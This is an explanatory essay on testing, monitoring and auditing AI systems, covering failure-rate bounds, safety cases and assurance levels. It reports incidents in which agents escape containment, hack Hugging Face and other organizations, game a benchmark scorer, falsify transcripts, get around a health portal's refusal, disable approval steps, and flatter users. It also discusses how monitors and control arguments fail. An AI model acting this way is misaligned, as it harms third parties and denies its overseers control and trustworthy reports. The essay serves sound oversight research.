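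Suppose an auditor testing the bank's billing assistant draws 3,000 questions at random from the bank's records and finds no answer that reveals another customer's data. Planted examples show that the grader catches 90 percent of such leaks. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the leak rate is 3/(0.9 × 3,000), or about 0.11 percent. The auditor could then report that "with 95 percent confidence, this system reveals another customer's data in no more than 0.11 percent of answers, under the conditions below."

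| Condition | Change that would void the finding |
|---|---|
| The model is the tested version, without further training | The supplier replaces the model, or the bank fine-tunes it |
| The system prompt matches the text on file | The bank tells the assistant to be less strict about proof of identity |
| The assistant can read only the account of the customer who is asking | The bank adds a search across all accounts |
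| The privacy filter runs at its tested setting | The bank loosens it after complaints about blocked questions |
| Customers ask about bills, in English or Malay | The bank opens the assistant to Tamil speakers or adds mortgage advice |
| No one knows of a reliable way past the safeguards | Someone posts a working jailbreak online |

Changing the assistant's logo would not affect the finding. Adding Tamil would invalidate it for the service as a whole, though it could still hold for the original customers. The jailbreak would invalidate it even though the system had not changed. Similarly, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that organizations' cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber. Attackers' tools had improved, even if the organizations' networks had not changed.

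The scheme depends on someone noticing the change. A program can compare the system prompt with the filed text every hour, but the bank may not know that its supplier has altered the model. To detect such a change, the bank could send the assistant 300 fresh test questions a day. Even with a perfect grader, a day's questions would reveal a rise in the leak rate to 1 percent about 95 percent of the time. They would reveal a rise to 0.5 percent, which is still well above the certified bound, about 78 percent of the time.

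A strict rule also has drawbacks. Some developers update their models almost weekly, so a finding that lapsed with every update would rarely be valid. A company might also delay a security fix to keep its certificate. Auditors could reduce this problem by deciding in advance which changes need only a repeat of the main tests. Repeating them for the billing assistant would be cheap, since 3,000 short exchanges cost about $66 at the prices for Claude Opus 5.5, plus the grading. Repeating them for biological weapons might be impossible, because the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and a developer could replace the model before the trial ended.

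For such harms, auditors can look for findings that depend on fewer conditions. If a model can't do something dangerous even with a strong scaffold and its safeguards off, the developer can change the filters without invalidating the result. New weights, fine-tuning or a better scaffold could still invalidate it. Once a model can do the dangerous thing without its safeguards, the auditor has to certify the safeguards and recheck them whenever they change.

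## What use after release has shown

Rechecking a system finds the problems an auditor already knows to look for. After release, people also use the system in situations that nobody tested, and any failure there is evidence about the earlier tests. A single failure refutes the claim that a system never does something. To learn more from it, investigators have to ask whether an earlier test covered the behavior, and whether the fault lay in the model, the barriers around it or the monitoring.

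A ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a well-documented failure in ordinary use. In three other cases, all from 2026, models got into outside organizations' real systems while OpenAI or Anthropic was still training or testing them. Those cases are weaker evidence about released products, because the models ran without many of the usual safeguards.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

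The update had gone through four kinds of check:

1. **Offline evaluations.** These were fixed test sets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
2. **Expert testing.** Staff spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check." Some testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
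3. **Safety evaluations.** These mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could do, along with bad answers about suicide or health. They could block a launch, and they didn't block this one.
4. **An A/B test.** A small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process. The company therefore had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few testers. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call."

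The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy because people often enjoy flattery, even though the involvement of real users makes it look like the most realistic of the four. The update also included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on them. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

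Monitoring after the release worked fairly quickly. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But the fault was easy to catch because it was common and showed up in ordinary conversations. Restoring the old model also couldn't undo anything people had done on the new one's advice.

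The fault lay in both the model and the choice of tests. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block launches over behavior problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test set that matched the previous year's use would have given these conversations too little weight.

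### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with its cyber filters turned off to see their full ability. The agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face and copied four of its private code repositories.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with filters on. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to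 learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they couldn't solve.

OpenAI wrote a test for this conduct only after the break-in, although Sol's frequent cheating in METR's June tests had hinted at the problem. At the time, OpenAI's record of catching such conduct itself partly reassured METR. That record is less reassuring now, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after it ended.

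The benchmark's flaws helped set off the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in the company's internal evaluations, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also became more likely to join in the longer they worked. A short test with only solvable tasks might have shown almost none of this behavior.

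The model, the containment and the monitoring all failed. Cheating and unauthorized probing had increased during the research model's training, which sometimes rewarded them, but OpenAI discovered the increase only when it reviewed the records later. The containment relied on a shared software service with undiscovered flaws, and the agents reached the internet through it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signals and failed to act on others. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. When the shared service crashed in early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the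 service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents regained internet access the next day.

OpenAI's best defense is that customers use a different system. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and system prompt could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It also ran Codex's automated reviewer on records of the attack, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

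These are good reasons not to assume that the July behavior carries over directly to customers' use. But a hundredfold reduction can leave a substantial risk if the starting rate is high. If that rate were the 48 percent that OpenAI later measured for Sol without production safeguards, the reduction would still leave about one run in 200. The reviewer's job was also easier than it would be in use, because the agents whose records it read had never faced it and so had not tried to get past it.

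### Anthropic's models and three real organizations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs involved three organizations, and the earliest was in April.

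In every case, the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. The models had instructions to break into a fictional target and attacked real ones instead.

The three models reacted differently when they came across signs that this was real:

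- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked one company in four runs. Each time it eventually recognized that the system was real, and each time it carried on. It got access to a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then talked itself into believing it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
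- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, later worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Mythos 5 did damage because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognize a test. Telling models during testing that nothing around them is real may therefore create a danger if they ever reach something real.

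Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly explains how the models got online, since they used an open connection and didn't have to break out, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after it knew the target was real. Anthropic itself says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behavior. The exercises measured hacking ability, so the scoring didn't penalize a model for failing to stop at a real system. Monitoring also failed, because the earliest transcripts were about three months old when Anthropic's review found them.

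Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped, but it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models were working on different exercises, and the evidence that a target was real may have been clearer in one than in another.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, a government portal for Medicare statistics refused access to an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending in Australia. The agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The incident happened while OpenAI was training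 its models and involved an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The harm seems to have been slight, but the case is in one way more worrying than the other two because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It had a research task much like those that customers give to agents, and it treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

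The published accounts don't mention any earlier test of whether an agent would accept such a refusal. In November, Hsu and Arnesen examined a similar test, of whether models respect warnings. The portal's access control also failed, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed at the time. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox.

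Similar shortcuts happen in ordinary use. In August, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency (ASD, 2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't undo it.

### A test that stopped a release

Incidents give a one-sided picture of testing because tests that work prevent them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

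For that decision, OpenAI needed only to find a serious failure in some setting that mattered, not to test every use. It can therefore take much less evidence to justify stopping a release than to justify going ahead. Nobody can know how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done, so nobody can compare the incidents that tests prevented with those they missed.

Still, the decision shows only that OpenAI's tests could detect this fault in this model. They might miss a different fault, as the checks on GPT-4o did.

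### Why incidents give no failure rate

The number of publicly known incidents depends on much more than how often a system fails:

known incidents = uses × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose the public knows of ten incidents in a billion uses. The failure rate is one in 100 million if people detect and disclose every failure, but one in a million if they detect only one in ten and disclose one in ten of those. Nobody has good figures for what share of failures people detect or what share of those they disclose.

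Anthropic's review is unusual because it gives the total number of runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so they are hardly independent. The total also includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the rate may have been far higher among runs in which it came across a real organization's system. And these were hacking exercises with safeguards off, so the one-in-23,500 figure can't be applied to ordinary customer requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

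There are signs that only a small share of incidents is detected. Hugging Face discovered the break-in to its systems, but the Australian government did not notice the access to its portal. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed the access to their own systems either. These unnoticed cases might never have come to light if the developers hadn't gone through old records.

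Disclosure is also patchy. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki until after Reuters broke the story. Outside researchers then traced agent activity to other websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026). They could trace it because the agents had left public edits and messages. An agent that quietly copied a file would leave much less for outsiders to find.

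Ranking developers by their number of incidents would penalize the ones that look hardest for incidents and disclose the most. A company that never searched its records could have no incidents on record. Public databases don't solve this, because they depend on the same disclosures. For example, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary of a press article about Anthropic's own announcement.

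### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can estimate a model's failure rate more precisely by releasing it to a small share of users first and counting both uses and failures. Suppose a service with a billion uses a day sends 1 percent of them to the new model. After three days, the model has been used 30 million times. If none of those uses failed, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in ten million, a much tighter bound than a few thousand test prompts can give. After a full release, there could still be up to 100 failures a day within that bound.

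The calculation assumes that someone would recognize a failure. If a monitor catches only a tenth of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises tenfold, to one in a million. OpenAI's A/B test of a faulty ChatGPT update was a small staged release, but it made the company more confident in the update because it measured user approval.

The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI has planned an "alpha" phase for people who volunteer to give feedback, and Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.1 only to customers it has vetted. Neither group is likely to include many people who want to do harm, and an attacker may need longer than the trial period to get past the safeguards.

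Finally, a staged release puts the people who take part, and those who live near them, at risk. This is acceptable for a chatbot that may flatter people, if the developer can withdraw it quickly, but not for finding out whether a model would help someone start an epidemic.

### What monitoring can catch

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI expanded its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The pausing rule may matter more than the faster alert, because on 27 June the run continued after the alert arrived.

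OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the attack, so catching that attack is weak evidence that it would catch the next one. The monitoring also works best when models write down what they are doing, as these agents did openly, but newer models tend to mention less of what they have noticed.

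Monitors also need accurate records. The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, all of them small trials. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if the monitors use a different set of logs. An auditor who relies on transcripts would have to find out which set can be trusted.

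There can also be too much material for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on site. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected one.

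### Making incident reports useful to auditors

An incident report is more useful as evidence if it describes the conditions as well as the damage. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they tried to deceive anyone. It also wants them to look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could allow the basic facts to be published sooner.

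Auditors of later models would also benefit from knowing how many comparable uses went without incident, which they need to calculate a failure rate, and how the model that failed performs when someone repeats the earlier tests on it. If it still passes, those tests can't detect this fault, so another model's passing them is no evidence that it lacks the fault. If it now fails, investigators can look at what changed between the original test and the incident, such as the weights, the tools or the time the model had to work.

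Developers can also turn an incident into a new test, as OpenAI did when it measured how often models would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. They can then compare models and safeguards under the same conditions. OpenAI's test will probably catch a repeat of the July attack. But the Medicare agent had no hacking task and no impossible benchmark to beat, so a model could pass the test and still ignore a website's refusal.

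## Safety cases as a way to combine evidence

Judging whether an AI system is safe usually takes more than one kind of evidence. A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Aircraft and car makers also use it, as do British railways, hospitals and managers of high-rise buildings.

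For example, the claim in a safety case for a lift might be that the lift won't fall while carrying up to eight people. The argument is that it can fall only if every cable and the emergency brake fail together. The evidence is load tests on the cables and the brake, and the engineers assume that somebody will inspect both every year. A skeptic might point out that a fire in the shaft could destroy the cables and the brake at once. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, because it defeats the argument unless the designers deal with it.

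An "acceptably safe" system may still carry some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable. The advantage of a safety case is that a reviewer can see which step of the argument lacks evidence, which is hard to see in a list of good test results.

### Three ways to argue that an AI system is safe

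*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for arguing that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model wouldn't cause it even if it could.

An inability argument depends on tests of what the model can do when its safeguards are off and testers have tried hard to elicit its abilities. It is the simplest of the three, because a model that can't write a working exploit can't write one for an attacker or for its own purposes. But if testers fail to elicit an ability, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried.

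An argument from safeguards, often called a control argument, depends on testing those safeguards with attacks. To check for misuse, red teamers try to get past the filters. To check for misconduct by the model itself, testers assume the model is malicious, have it try to do damage, and count how often the monitoring catches it.

An argument that a model is trustworthy depends on tests of its behavior. Evaluation awareness weakens this argument the most, because a model could pass by behaving well only when it suspects it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument for much more powerful systems, based on deferring to AI advisers that have proved credible. This mostly shifts the question to why anyone should trust the advisers.

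The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm, but developers lose this argument as their models improve. In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose test results no longer ruled out an ability to undermine monitoring or underperform on purpose. Its developer would have to argue instead that safeguards would prevent harm or that the model could be trusted.

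In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a model inability argument about hacking for the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support this. The first is that the system wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. To support the first, a developer works out how attackers might use the model, designs tasks that stand in for the steps of those attacks, and tests the model on them.

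Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports the second claim with evidence but no argument. This matters because a set of known attacks can't include novel ones. Developers also can't use the template for the strongest current models. Anthropic's Firefox test, for example, leaves little doubt that Claude Mythos 5.1 can write working exploits.

### A case for a shop's assistant

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. It can write replies but has no tools. The shop's main worry is that the assistant will wrongly tell people they can't have a refund. Its top claim is that the assistant is acceptably safe in this respect for customers who write in English on the shop's website, for the next six months. Four narrower claims support it:

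1. The assistant can't move money or change an order. An engineer inspects the system and confirms that it can only produce text. This holds whatever the model tries to do.
2. It wrongly denies a refund in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. During a trial, staff read 3,500 randomly chosen conversations and found no such mistake. They had caught 90 percent of the mistakes that the shop planted to check them, so the upper bound is 3/(0.9 × 3,500), or about 0.095 percent.
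3. The next six months will resemble the trial. The shop keeps the same model and instructions, and staff continue to read a sample of conversations.
4. This error rate is acceptable. With 50,000 conversations, the assistant could mislead up to about 48 customers, and the shop will pay anyone who complains.

A reviewer now looks for defeaters. A change in consumer law could make the assistant's old answers wrong, so someone has to watch for changes. The fourth claim has a worse problem, because customers who believe a wrong answer won't complain. The shop can address this by adding a link to a human adviser whenever the assistant denies a refund. The top claim doesn't cover harm to a customer who asks about chest pains, so the shop needs a separate argument for that, perhaps based on a filter that sends a fixed reply to medical questions.

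With these fixes, the evidence supports the top claim reasonably well. The third part is still a forecast, but the shop can check it every week, and a mistake costs someone only the price of a kettle.

### Widening the claim

Suppose the shop now gives the assistant a web browser, an email account and the power to issue refunds, so that it can track down lost parcels. The first claim is no longer true. The second covers only what the assistant writes to customers, not what it does on web pages. An attacker can put instructions for the assistant on a web page, and testing the assistant on a random sample of ordinary pages would not bound how often such attacks succeed.

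The shop can still support some claims about this agent. If the payment system limits refunds to a total of £500 a day, the shop can't lose more than that per day through refunds, even if the model is malicious. The agent must not be able to change the limit, since GPT-6 Astra turned off approval steps in one of OpenAI's simulations. The shop could also restrict the browser to the websites of five couriers and have a person approve each email.

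If the agent can visit any website, no such limit applies to the harm it might do to outsiders, so the shop has to argue that the agent won't overstep. The shop could build imitation websites that refuse access and record how the agent responds. After 3,000 runs without a violation, it could claim that the agent oversteps in no more than one run in 1,000 on sites like these. The evidence doesn't support extending that claim to the open internet, because the agent may have recognized the imitations and real websites will present obstacles the shop never thought of. The OpenAI agent that got around the Medicare portal's refusal was doing an ordinary research task.

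OpenAI makes a similar judgment about its own training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company wrote that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so frontier training should have no live internet access. Once customers use a model, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls built into the system.

A claim that a model is safe in any foreseeable use fails even earlier, when its author tries to divide it into parts. The author must show that the list of harms, users and settings is complete, and no test can establish that, however long the list is. The other parts of the claim also change from one use to another. A filter may protect one product and be absent from the next, and a level of risk that is acceptable in a shop would be too high in a hospital.

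### Cases that developers have published

In an unusually explicit safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, as used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and what surrounds it, to cause such harm. It then presented test results as evidence that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

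*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months looking for flaws in this argument. They found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run services such as Search and Android.

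The reviewers also disputed that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which nobody had hidden, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In their other main example, an erroneous software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. This example is weaker because the reviewers had set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion.

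The reviewers judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacks these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks them in deployment. The shop's evidence about its agent also didn't extend from tests to deployment. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it only as research.

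Anthropic has published similar arguments as risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of actions that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed with Anthropic's rating of "very low but not negligible" but considered several of the supporting claims weak. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record is reasonable evidence for deciding whether to keep offering a model, but a developer doesn't have it when deciding whether to release one. In a second review, METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment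 assessment was. An insensitive assessment would miss many faults, so finding none would be weak evidence that the model has none.

### Putting a number on confidence

Readers of a safety case will want to know how likely its top claim is to be true. That probability is different from the risk the claim describes. For example, the shop can be 85 percent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000.

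Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate this confidence for a fragment of the hacking template with seven parts, all of which have to be true. They used two methods. The first multiplies the probabilities of the parts, as if they were independent. The second adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one. For 95 percent confidence in the whole, the two methods give almost the same requirement for each part:

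0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993, and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

Each of the seven parts therefore needs about 99.3 percent confidence. If each had only 90 percent, confidence in the whole would be 48 percent when calculated by multiplying the seven confidence levels, or 30 percent when calculated by adding the doubts. A complete case has many more parts than this fragment. If it had 70, each would need more than 99.9 percent confidence.

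Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence consistent with the individual figures, so that figure holds even if the parts are linked. Links are a bigger problem when an author offers several strands of evidence for the same claim. Suppose two strands each have a 10 percent chance of being unsound, and either is enough to establish the claim. If they are independent, both fail only 1 percent of the time. If half of each strand's doubt instead comes from one shared flaw, such as the model recognizing both tests, both fail about 5.3 percent of the time, and confidence drops from 99 percent to just under 95. Adding more strands with the same flaw could never raise it above 95 percent.

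A better remedy is to add evidence that doesn't depend on the shared assumption. The shop's £500 limit works whether or not the model recognizes tests, so inspecting the payment system adds more to the safety case than a third set of imitation websites would.

The probabilities in these calculations are mostly judgments. To make them reproducible, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, compare reasons and revise. They used language models in place of the experts. Anyone can repeat the procedure, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and models with similar training may overlook the same things.

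The reviewers of DeepMind's case declined to publish point estimates because they considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. Two of them tried to weigh the evidence formally and found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful.

Rough figures can still help an author decide what to work on. If the shop has 1 percent doubt about its system's configuration, 5 percent about its error rate and 10 percent about whether the coming months will resemble the trial, it should improve its monitoring before it reads another thousand old conversations. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they could reduce confidence, whether they break the argument's logic, how likely they are to be real and how much work resolving them would take. They also point out that a developer can often justify more confidence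 in a bounded claim, such as a maximum probability of losses above a certain size, than in a claim that there is no risk.

### Arguing toward a wanted conclusion

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release a model. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that this harms researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Developers do face commercial pressure. According to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes security reports seriously.

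Feakins and colleagues agree that much of the criticism applies to current AI safety cases. Safety engineers themselves call it "paper safety" when a case merely rubber-stamps a decision. But Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed only the last part of the method. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not just because test planes didn't crash. An AI developer should likewise start the safety case before training, when it can still change the data to limit what the model learns about weapons, and keep revising the case until the model is retired.

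Starting a safety case early gives its writers more chances to fix problems, but it doesn't make them neutral, so someone else has to challenge the argument. DeepMind's reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and wrote three "counter-cases" against the main parts of the argument. One questioned the argument's reliance on human oversight, since an AI system can produce more work than people can realistically check.

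Clymer and colleagues had suggested something similar, a "risk case" that reviewers would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence and others considered and rejected risk cases. But those were meant to replace safety cases, so their rejection is weak evidence against using both. The DeepMind review modestly supports using both, because its counter-cases included objections that the original argument had not addressed.

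Challenging a safety case this way is slow, with one round of review taking about four person-months. The author can save reviewers time by listing known defeaters in advance and explaining why each unresolved one is tolerable. DeepMind listed some, but the reviewers found no estimate of the risk these posed and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable.

The comparison with older industries has another limit, which outside review can't remove. Engineers developed safety cases mainly for accidents, and Feakins and colleagues note that arguments about security have traditionally been a separate field. Unlike an accidental fault such as a corroded cable, an attacker will deliberately look for a step that the engineers forgot, and a misaligned model might too.

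### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" and should ideally amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behavior emerges at each level of ability.

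The documentation would cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
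3. Auditors get enough access to check the argument.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissenting report directly addresses the worry about one-sided authors, though the dissenter and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI. The fourth rule would probably not have prevented the July attack, since staff responded to the June alert and said the run could continue. The fifth rule might have helped, because OpenAI learned in early July that agents had taken control of a shared service meant to help contain them.

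In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that they work by listing risks, the same problem that defeats a claim that a model is safe in any foreseeable use. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misconduct as an incident even if something prevents it.

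The objection has less force for a training run than for a public product. A developer chooses the tasks and tools in a training run and can disconnect the machines from the internet, so it can argue that the model is isolated without listing everything the model might try. Engineers can test that isolation by attacking it, and OpenAI says teams of its strongest models do this continuously. But a single missed gap can defeat the argument. The week before OpenAI published the guidelines, it paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

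## What outside auditors can see, and whom they answer to

OpenAI's proposed guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the argument for a training run. How much access an auditor needs depends on what they are trying to show. With a week of chat access, an auditor can show that a model answers a dangerous question. To show that the developer is not running a riskier model elsewhere in the company, the auditor would need records of what all the company's computers are doing.

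### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at level 1 trust most of what the company tells them, while those at level 4 assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion this could support | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, through its programming interface, plus some internal documents | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
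| 2. Moderate | Months, with a partial view of the model's internals, samples of training logs and interviews with staff | We reproduced the company's own ability tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years, with full access to every model and the right to examine anything | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties |
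| 4. Very high | Continuous access, tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts don't know about |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if there was investment in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods. They considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year, but called these figures very uncertain.

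A level 1 finding covers a single system, so it can be correct even when the main danger is in another one. Developers also keep research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, which an audit of the public GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered.

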